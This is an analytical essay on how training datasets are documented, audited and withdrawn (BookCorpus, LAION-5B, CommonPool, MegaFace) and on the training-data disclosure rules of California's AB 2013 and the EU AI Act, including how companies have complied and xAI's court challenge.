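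The audits influenced later work. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's thesis, lists among their effects the blurring of faces in ImageNet and the creation of PASS, an image dataset without people. Birhane was one of the auditors, but the blurring at least is easy to confirm.

### Outsiders write a datasheet for BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of free e-books that researchers took from the self-publishing site Smashwords in 2015. Google used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it to train its first GPT model. Its makers had described it only briefly and had stopped distributing it by 2021. That year, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent, who had no part in making it, wrote a datasheet for it.

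Gebru and colleagues had compiled their datasheet for the film reviews mainly from published documents. Bandy and Vincent also examined the data files. The makers had reported 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were distinct. Just over a third of the files were repeats, which give some authors' work extra weight in training. About a quarter of the books were romances. Many contained copyright notices that seemed to forbid this kind of copying.

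These discoveries support the argument that datasheets help readers, though the useful answers came from an investigation. If Bandy and Vincent had filled in the datasheet from the makers' description, they would have repeated the figure of 11,038. Outsiders with access to the files can find duplicates, skews and legal notices, but they can't learn the makers' reasons or what alternatives they rejected unless somebody wrote it down or agrees to an interview.

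The datasheet also came three years after BERT and GPT. It could help someone choosing training data in 2021, but it could not undo the effect of the repeated romance novels on a model that had already been trained. There was also no requirement for anyone to respond to it.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B and passports in CommonPool

By the 2020s, image datasets had become too large for anyone to look through. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes billions of web links to images and their captions. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of its LAION-400M collection, found pornography and malignant stereotypes. The auditors nevertheless opposed withdrawing the collection, because researchers have few other chances to study such data. They recommended a licence limiting its use outside research. LAION released the much larger LAION-5B in 2022.

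In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION promptly took down both collections. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, having removed 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations, which keep lists of known abuse images. It also released the information needed to remove the same entries from older copies.

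LAION's response was the most complete of those described here because it provided a way to correct derivatives as well as the original dataset. It could not correct image generators already trained on the data, such as early versions of Stable Diffusion. The lists also cover only abuse images that someone has already reported.

Ordinary checks would almost certainly have missed these links. In a dataset of about 5.5 billion entries, 2,236 is roughly one in 2.5 million. Someone who examined 10,000 random entries would have had about a 0.4 per cent chance of seeing one.

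CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions, was released in 2023. In 2025 Rachel Hong and colleagues reported an audit of about 0.1 per cent of it. They found images of passports, credit cards and birth certificates, as well as more than 800 job application documents that they confirmed belonged to real people. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed about 102 million faces. The dataset was still available when their study came out.

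LAION-5B and CommonPool are a better test of datasheets than the older cases, because both had one. Tiny Images, ImageNet, BookCorpus and the two face datasets predate "Datasheets for Datasets", so their faults can't count as failures of datasheets. The newer datasheets described how the makers had collected the data, but the makers could not warn readers about particular documents or links they had never seen. A datasheet question about whether a dataset contains personal information is useful only if someone checks, and checking datasets this large requires software, samples and a budget.

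### Who had to answer

In all these cases outsiders exposed the fault, usually years after release. The questioning and judgement in Bovens's scheme therefore took place, mostly through research papers and the press. The makers were less consistent in explaining themselves. Luccioni and colleagues compared six withdrawn or corrected datasets and found that three had disappeared from their websites without explanation.

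A fourth dataset, MegaFace, contained photographs of faces from the sharing site Flickr. The New York Times suggested that using them might violate an Illinois privacy law. MegaFace's makers later withdrew it, stating on its website that the project had met its goals and that maintaining the data would be a burden. They did not mention the controversy. They had relied on Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photograph, but as Prabhu and Birhane point out, such a licence deals with copyright, not with the consent of the person in the picture. A datasheet could have recorded the licence correctly without revealing that problem.

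When a dataset's faults were exposed, its makers usually chose to withdraw it. This hurt their reputation somewhat, and they lost a dataset they had often finished using. The people in the pictures had no formal role. Nobody had to notify them, and they had no say in whether derivatives of the dataset stayed online.

Regulators can impose more. Luccioni and colleagues describe a 2021 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and Ever, a photo storage company that had trained face recognition on its customers' pictures without properly telling them. Ever had to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. The order could cover the models because Ever held both them and the photos. A public dataset may have thousands of holders in many countries, and no regulator has a list of them.

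### Proposals for withdrawing data properly

Luccioni and colleagues propose that makers who withdraw a dataset should publish a deprecation report with six parts:

1. The reasons for the withdrawal.
2. A plan for ending access, telling users and dealing with derivatives.
3. A way to appeal.
4. A timetable.
5. Rules for who may still see the data, such as auditors.
6. A check by conferences that new papers don't use it.

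Crawford and Paglen argue that researchers need to be able to study a dataset that has shaped systems in everyday use, and deleting it would prevent that. The fifth part, a sealed copy for auditors, keeps the dataset available for study without supplying new training data.

The worked example, an imaginary dataset of faces, handles appeals and timing less well. Its appeal process is designed for users who want to keep the data longer, and the people in the photographs have no equivalent way to object if the lab grants an extension. The example also leaves the dataset online for 30 days after the announcement, which gives users time to adjust but also leaves time for anyone to copy it. Somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it. The framework allows a faster timetable when the harm is urgent.

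A report is useful only if people find it, so Luccioni and colleagues also want each dataset to have a DOI, a permanent identifier like those of journal articles. The DOI would still lead to the report after the data was gone. They cite research showing that only about 3 per cent of computer vision datasets have a DOI. Peng and colleagues found none among the 38 datasets they checked, and in 42 of 446 cases they couldn't work out which dataset a paper had used. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that sites hosting datasets keep the report and the original description at the DOI, which would have preserved MS-Celeb-1M's licence.

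Identifiers don't alert people who downloaded the data years ago. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) calls for change notices that would reach people who keep copies or derived datasets. Some datasets no longer have anyone who could issue such a notice. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups declare benchmarks obsolete and publish lists of them. It also calls for extra transparency, because these bodies have their own motives.

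Sometimes a warning is more appropriate than a withdrawal. Labeled Faces in the Wild began in 2007 as a research test that software did badly on. As the software improved, companies started using the test to promote their products. Of the results on its website, 3 of the 38 from before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 from after 2016. In 2019 its makers added a disclaimer that nobody should use it to judge a commercial system, partly because it under-represents many groups. Datasheets include a question about who will maintain a dataset, but in this case only the use of the data had changed. Peng and colleagues therefore want makers to keep reviewing how people use their data, though they acknowledge that this adds to work that already earns little credit.

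Conferences have adopted parts of these proposals. NeurIPS introduced a code of ethics in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) is signed by the chairs of the committee behind the code, one of whom also co-wrote the deprecation framework. Under the code, authors should use withdrawn datasets only to audit or criticise them. NeurIPS refers authors to a list of such datasets and may reject papers that break the rules. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) name DukeMTMC-ReID, the derived dataset that accounted for most uses of DukeMTMC in 2020.

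Dataset directories have also changed a little. In 2026 a community-run copy of Papers with Code still listed *DukeMTMC-reID*, but its entry ended with an unexplained note that the dataset "has been retracted". Nobody seems to have repeated the count of papers since NeurIPS adopted its code, so the code's effect on the use of withdrawn data is unknown. There is also little sign that dataset makers routinely publish deprecation reports, or that any organisation tracks derivatives across the field.

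### The datasets that never appear

These histories are a biased sample because they include only datasets whose faults somebody found and publicised. Most of the examples are famous, and all were open enough for outsiders to examine. Prabhu and Birhane could say very little about JFT-300M, a private Google collection of more than 300 million images. Google had not even explained what the name stood for. Companies have other reasons to keep their data secret, including the risk of copyright suits. An organisation that publishes its data can therefore look worse than one that keeps similarly flawed data private.

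The sample also leaves out cases where documentation prevented a fault. If a question in a datasheet led someone to abandon a plan to film students, there would be no dataset to withdraw and probably no paper about it. The sample can therefore show how faults survive and spread, but not how often documentation prevents them. To estimate that, auditors would need to choose datasets at random, including private ones, and examine documented and undocumented ones with equal care.

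## Disclosure laws and what companies published under them

Bandy and Vincent could count the duplicate books in BookCorpus because they had the files. The companies behind today's best-known language models mostly keep their training data private, so outsiders depend on what those companies choose or are required to disclose. California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement, which regulators have been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Most dataset cards are still voluntary, so the two laws are a rough test of whether documentation improves when it is required.

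### California's twelve items

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. Before releasing such a system or substantially changing it, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training data on its own website. The statute, which the legislation database AGORA reprints, lists twelve things to include:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
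2. how the datasets further the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the types of data points or, for labelled data, the types of labels
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
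9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. when the developer collected it
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which AI models generate

Half of these items begin with "whether", which encourages the yes-or-no answers that Gebru and colleagues tried to avoid. Only the fourth mentions labels, and a developer can satisfy it without explaining who assigned them or by what rule.

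Some of the bill's vagueness came from bargaining. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill from its introduction in January 2024. An Assembly committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data was behind a product. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what data had trained the systems that might evaluate them. Opponents objected to loose definitions and weak protection for trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" to "a high-level summary", allowed ranges for the number of data points, and limited the bill to generative AI.

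That limit excludes much of the software that ranks people. The health algorithm, for example, is not generative, so its developer would not have to give Californians a summary. The limit probably also excludes many of the systems for assessing employees that worried the Labor Federation.

The statute also has no enforcement procedure, no penalty and no exemption for trade secrets, and it doesn't define "high-level", as the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The most likely route to enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend largely on how a court counted violations, since it would take 6,000 of them to reach $15 million.

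Private parties can sue under the same law, but only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. An author whose book is in the training data would do better to sue over copyright. Shen and colleagues point out that developers therefore have a reason to disclose as little as possible, because a candid summary could help such an author's lawsuit, while the penalty for a vague one is small and uncertain.

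### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, partly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The European Commission issued a six-page template in July 2025, which its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". One section identifies the model and the amount of data, another covers public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, and the last covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

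Rights-holders had hoped for more, and the European Federation of Journalists criticized the result in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duty for the first year. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company could face far larger fines than in California.

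The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Mätzler found the requests more complicated than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The office can now question a provider, which is the second of Bovens's four steps. It also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, so a data worker who knows that a summary is false has somewhere to report it. No fine over a training-data summary seems to have followed yet.

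### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI has published statements under both laws, so we can compare one company's disclosures in two formats. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in about 270 words, while its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one model in seven pages. The table also includes Anthropic's California statement, large parts of which appear in two commentaries, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.

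| What a datasheet would cover | OpenAI, California | Anthropic, California | OpenAI, EU (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | "Billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Web crawler, third parties, labelling services, users, synthetic data | Similar types, but names Common Crawl, the crawler GPTBot, and three models that generated data |
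| Dates | From about 2018, continuing | Vary by model; refers readers to its model or system cards | About March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled data |
| Who made or labelled it | "Human trainers and researchers" | "Data labeling services" | Vendors and "experienced professionals" |
| Consent | Users can opt out | "Opted-in user contributions" | Users can opt out; website owners can turn the crawler away |
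| Cleaning | "A variety of techniques" | Tools to obscure sensitive data | Filters for quality, duplicates, safety, personal information and illegal content |
| How people's answers became labels | Nothing | Lists "human preference data" as a type | Nothing |

OpenAI disclosed more in the EU template. It named its crawler and the models that had generated synthetic data (GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4), and it gave a size band for each type of content. This fits the evidence from Hugging Face and other repositories, where short factual answers are more common if there is a field for them. The size bands are crude, though, and all four of OpenAI's answers are in the top band, which has no upper limit.

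The company gave its vaguest answers where precise ones would most have helped someone with a claim. It listed only kinds of site, such as "community and general-interest sites", in the field for the most relevant domain names it had crawled. Asked whether it had commercial licences from rights-holders, it ticked "Other" instead of yes or no and described "broad partnerships". It listed Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages that part of the training data contained.

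OpenAI also gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, but the company was founded in December 2015. Somebody else must have collected the earliest pages, yet OpenAI names only its own crawler. There may be a simple explanation, such as an older archive, and the AI Office could ask for it.

Both laws leave out most of what a reader would need to understand the labels people give to training data. Developers of language models often pay people to pick the better of two answers, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Neither California's twelve items nor the EU template has a specific place for these people's backgrounds, pay, instructions or disagreements. California asks why a developer cleaned its data, while the template's compulsory questions on processing cover only opt-outs and illegal content.

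### Answers that could fit any company

Developers have answered even California's direct questions in general terms. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has a numbered heading for each question. Under purpose, the company writes that its datasets further its mission to unite "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". OpenAI says it cleans its data to improve "the performance and accuracy" of its models, a reason that presumably applies to any developer. Shen and colleagues found that Google has one short statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube, though Google admits in it that the datasets may include copyrighted material.

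Johnston examined Anthropic's statement item by item. Anthropic gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", which is almost certainly far too low, since Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. Anthropic refers readers to a model's card for the collection dates of public data, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The company also writes that its data may include consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in what it acquired, which would be true of any dataset.

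The statement also omits some known sources. In 2024 Anthropic hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and court cases revealed that it had downloaded pirated collections, including Books3. Johnston argues that the summary should include both sources, because the law covers models released since 2022. Anthropic could reply that a high-level summary doesn't have to list individual sources.

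Johnston suspects that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote the document. The detection program Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated. Johnston infers a 99.99 per cent chance that this is right from the program's advertised false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. That doesn't follow, because the rate measures how often the program flags human writing. The file's title also still contained the word "DRAFT".

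In another, more revealing test, Johnston gave Claude the text of the law and asked for a deliberately vague policy for an imaginary AI lab. Some of Claude's phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. If a program can write much of a disclosure without any facts about the company, readers can't learn much about the company from that disclosure. The result also supports Gebru and colleagues' worry about automation.

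Both Johnston and Shen and colleagues nevertheless regard Anthropic's statement as more detailed than those of its main competitors.

### Counting and grading the summaries

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many developers comply with the California law. Two weeks after it took effect, Goodwin had seen statements from OpenAI and Anthropic and noted a lack of others. The European summaries are easier to compare because they follow the template.

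*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether a summary includes the provider's name. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight for the check's importance. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, and checks on accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness grade. One researcher scored each summary and another reviewed the scores with them. They recorded no disagreements, which is less reassuring than agreement between two people scoring separately.

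In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues first looked for training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. The duty to publish them had applied to new models for five months by then, and Open Future had already complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released models without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort and colleagues did find four summaries from smaller or non-profit developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled one. The summary for the Swiss model family Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 93 per cent, while Microsoft's document scored 33 per cent. Microsoft had answered the question of whether it trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

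By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the researchers' group, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, of which it has graded 64. The table gives some of the grades, on a scale from A+ to F.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
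|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Enforcement probably explains much of the increase. The first versions of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) are dated 30 and 29 July, just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Some summaries might have appeared anyway, because companies released more models during the year, and Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working out the requirements.

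The threat of fines has had less effect on the quality of the summaries. Only 15 of the 64 graded summaries received a B or better for transparency, and most of those 15 came from smaller developers. Every graded summary from the six companies that had published nothing in January received a C or C+. The lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Some didn't identify their crawlers, so website owners couldn't block them. xAI's summary for Grok listed no measures against child sexual abuse material, which Thiel found links to in LAION-5B. The summaries were also hard to find, and the researchers came across some only by accident.

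The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't. Fourteen are Google's, but Google uses one document for a whole family of models, so some may already be covered. A blog post by Maynard adds that a missing summary often means only that the model is older and has a later deadline, so a simple count of who has published is a poor measure of openness.

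A developer with a simple pipeline can easily get a high grade. Bria, for example, trains only on licensed data, and the template requires little detail about such data. More importantly, the evaluators can't see the training data. On its page *Claude Opus 5* (2026), AI Accountability Lab scores the general information at 93 per cent for correctness and 48 per cent for clarity. The correctness score presumably means that the answers are in the right form and consistent with public facts, since no outsider could check the rest.

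Food labelling shows why unchecked labels are a problem. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48 per cent were mislabelled for vitamins A and C. Even so, the two agencies responsible for food labels later gave up random sampling. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but there is no comparable test for whether a company has described its training data correctly.

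The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, is a second measure. Its December 2025 edition found that training data was among the most opaque subjects, particularly how companies acquire it and what it is like. The standard for a point isn't especially high. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earns the point for its methods of acquiring data with a passage that lists types of source and explains that its crawler follows website owners' instructions and avoids password-protected pages. The passage names no website or supplier. Companies that miss this point have presumably disclosed even less.

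Shen and colleagues think the index is useful for comparing companies, but they find it unclear what each indicator should achieve, such as protecting copyright or privacy. A company could gain points without making copyright or privacy protections easier to enforce.

### xAI's case against California

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California in the last days of December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect. It makes two main constitutional arguments. Under the First Amendment, it objects that the state is forcing it to speak, and wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require a compelling reason and a closely tailored rule. Under the Fifth Amendment, it argues that making it reveal trade secrets would take its property. It also considers the statute too vague to follow.

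Shen and colleagues quote xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the summaries would benefit competitors a lot but consumers little. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI added in a later filing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

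California treats the summaries as factual information about a product, like a label, for which the First Amendment test is easier to pass. Its lawyers argue that the information helps people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. They also point out that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI weakened its position by posting its own California disclosure, which names only broad groups of sources.

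On 4 March 2026 the district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block enforcement while the case continued. Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling was preliminary, and the constitutional questions remain open. On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

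California's defence could make the law harder to enforce. The state told the court that broad descriptions are enough, and a law that demands less is easier to justify under the First Amendment. But that argument would make it awkward for the state to prosecute OpenAI or Anthropic for writing broad descriptions. Even if xAI loses the case, the law could end up requiring very little of it.

### Whether to list contents or explain choices

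A sociological objection to these laws is that they require the wrong information. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that people who know what is in a dataset still don't know why it is there, so they can't contest the decision to include it. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but nobody outside the companies knows how these find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on other crawlers has shown that such decisions can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. A complete list of the pages collected would reveal such a bias, but not whether anyone had considered it or what alternatives they rejected.

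Orr also criticises how people document datasets. They work by trial and error, then describe the process as an orderly series of steps, so readers can't tell where somebody hesitated or could have decided differently. The film-review datasheet had this fault, and requiring more detail about the dataset's contents would not have revealed Nathan's relabelling.

The EU summary exists partly to help people enforce their rights, and a copyright holder often needs to know only whether a company used their work. Even a thin summary can help a little. An illustrator might wonder whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the drawings on their website. OpenAI's summary states that the company used more than a billion images and that its crawler is called GPTBot, so the illustrator can instruct the crawler to stay away. They can't find out whether it has already visited, because OpenAI gave only a general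 answer in the template's field for listing domains.

Shen and colleagues match each aim of disclosure to the least information that would serve it. A written description is enough to learn whether a company uses personal data. People who want to know whether their own name or drawing is in the data would need a way to submit it and get a yes or no. An auditor judging whether the data represents a population fairly would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Neither law gives the public a right to either kind of access.

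Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for disclosure. A model can learn from a passage without ever repeating it, so failing to find the passage in its output doesn't show that the company didn't train on it. Researchers have also shown that a model can join fragments of other texts into an exact copy of a passage that was not in its training data, so a match isn't conclusive proof of training either.

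A service that disclosed more by answering questions about individual works would be expensive to run, could reveal how a company builds its data, and would bring lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits is presumably one reason companies resist fuller disclosure. In December 2025 a representative of OpenAI urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, and pointed instead to the company's agreements with publishers (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency*, 2025). Open Future (2024), which campaigns for open data, accepts that trade secrets exist but argues that they should not be a blanket excuse for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want.

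Orr's remedy is more explanation of the reasons for choices, but the California statements show how easily companies can answer a public question about motives with advertising. Two of the twelve required items already concern purposes, and in response Inflection cited emotional intelligence and OpenAI cited performance and accuracy. A regulator who can ask follow-up questions in private might get further, because a company could explain its labelling rules or its choice of websites without revealing them to competitors. The AI Office now has the power to ask such questions. But the people who took the photographs, wrote the posts and labelled the answers would not see the replies, and would have to trust the office to judge them.
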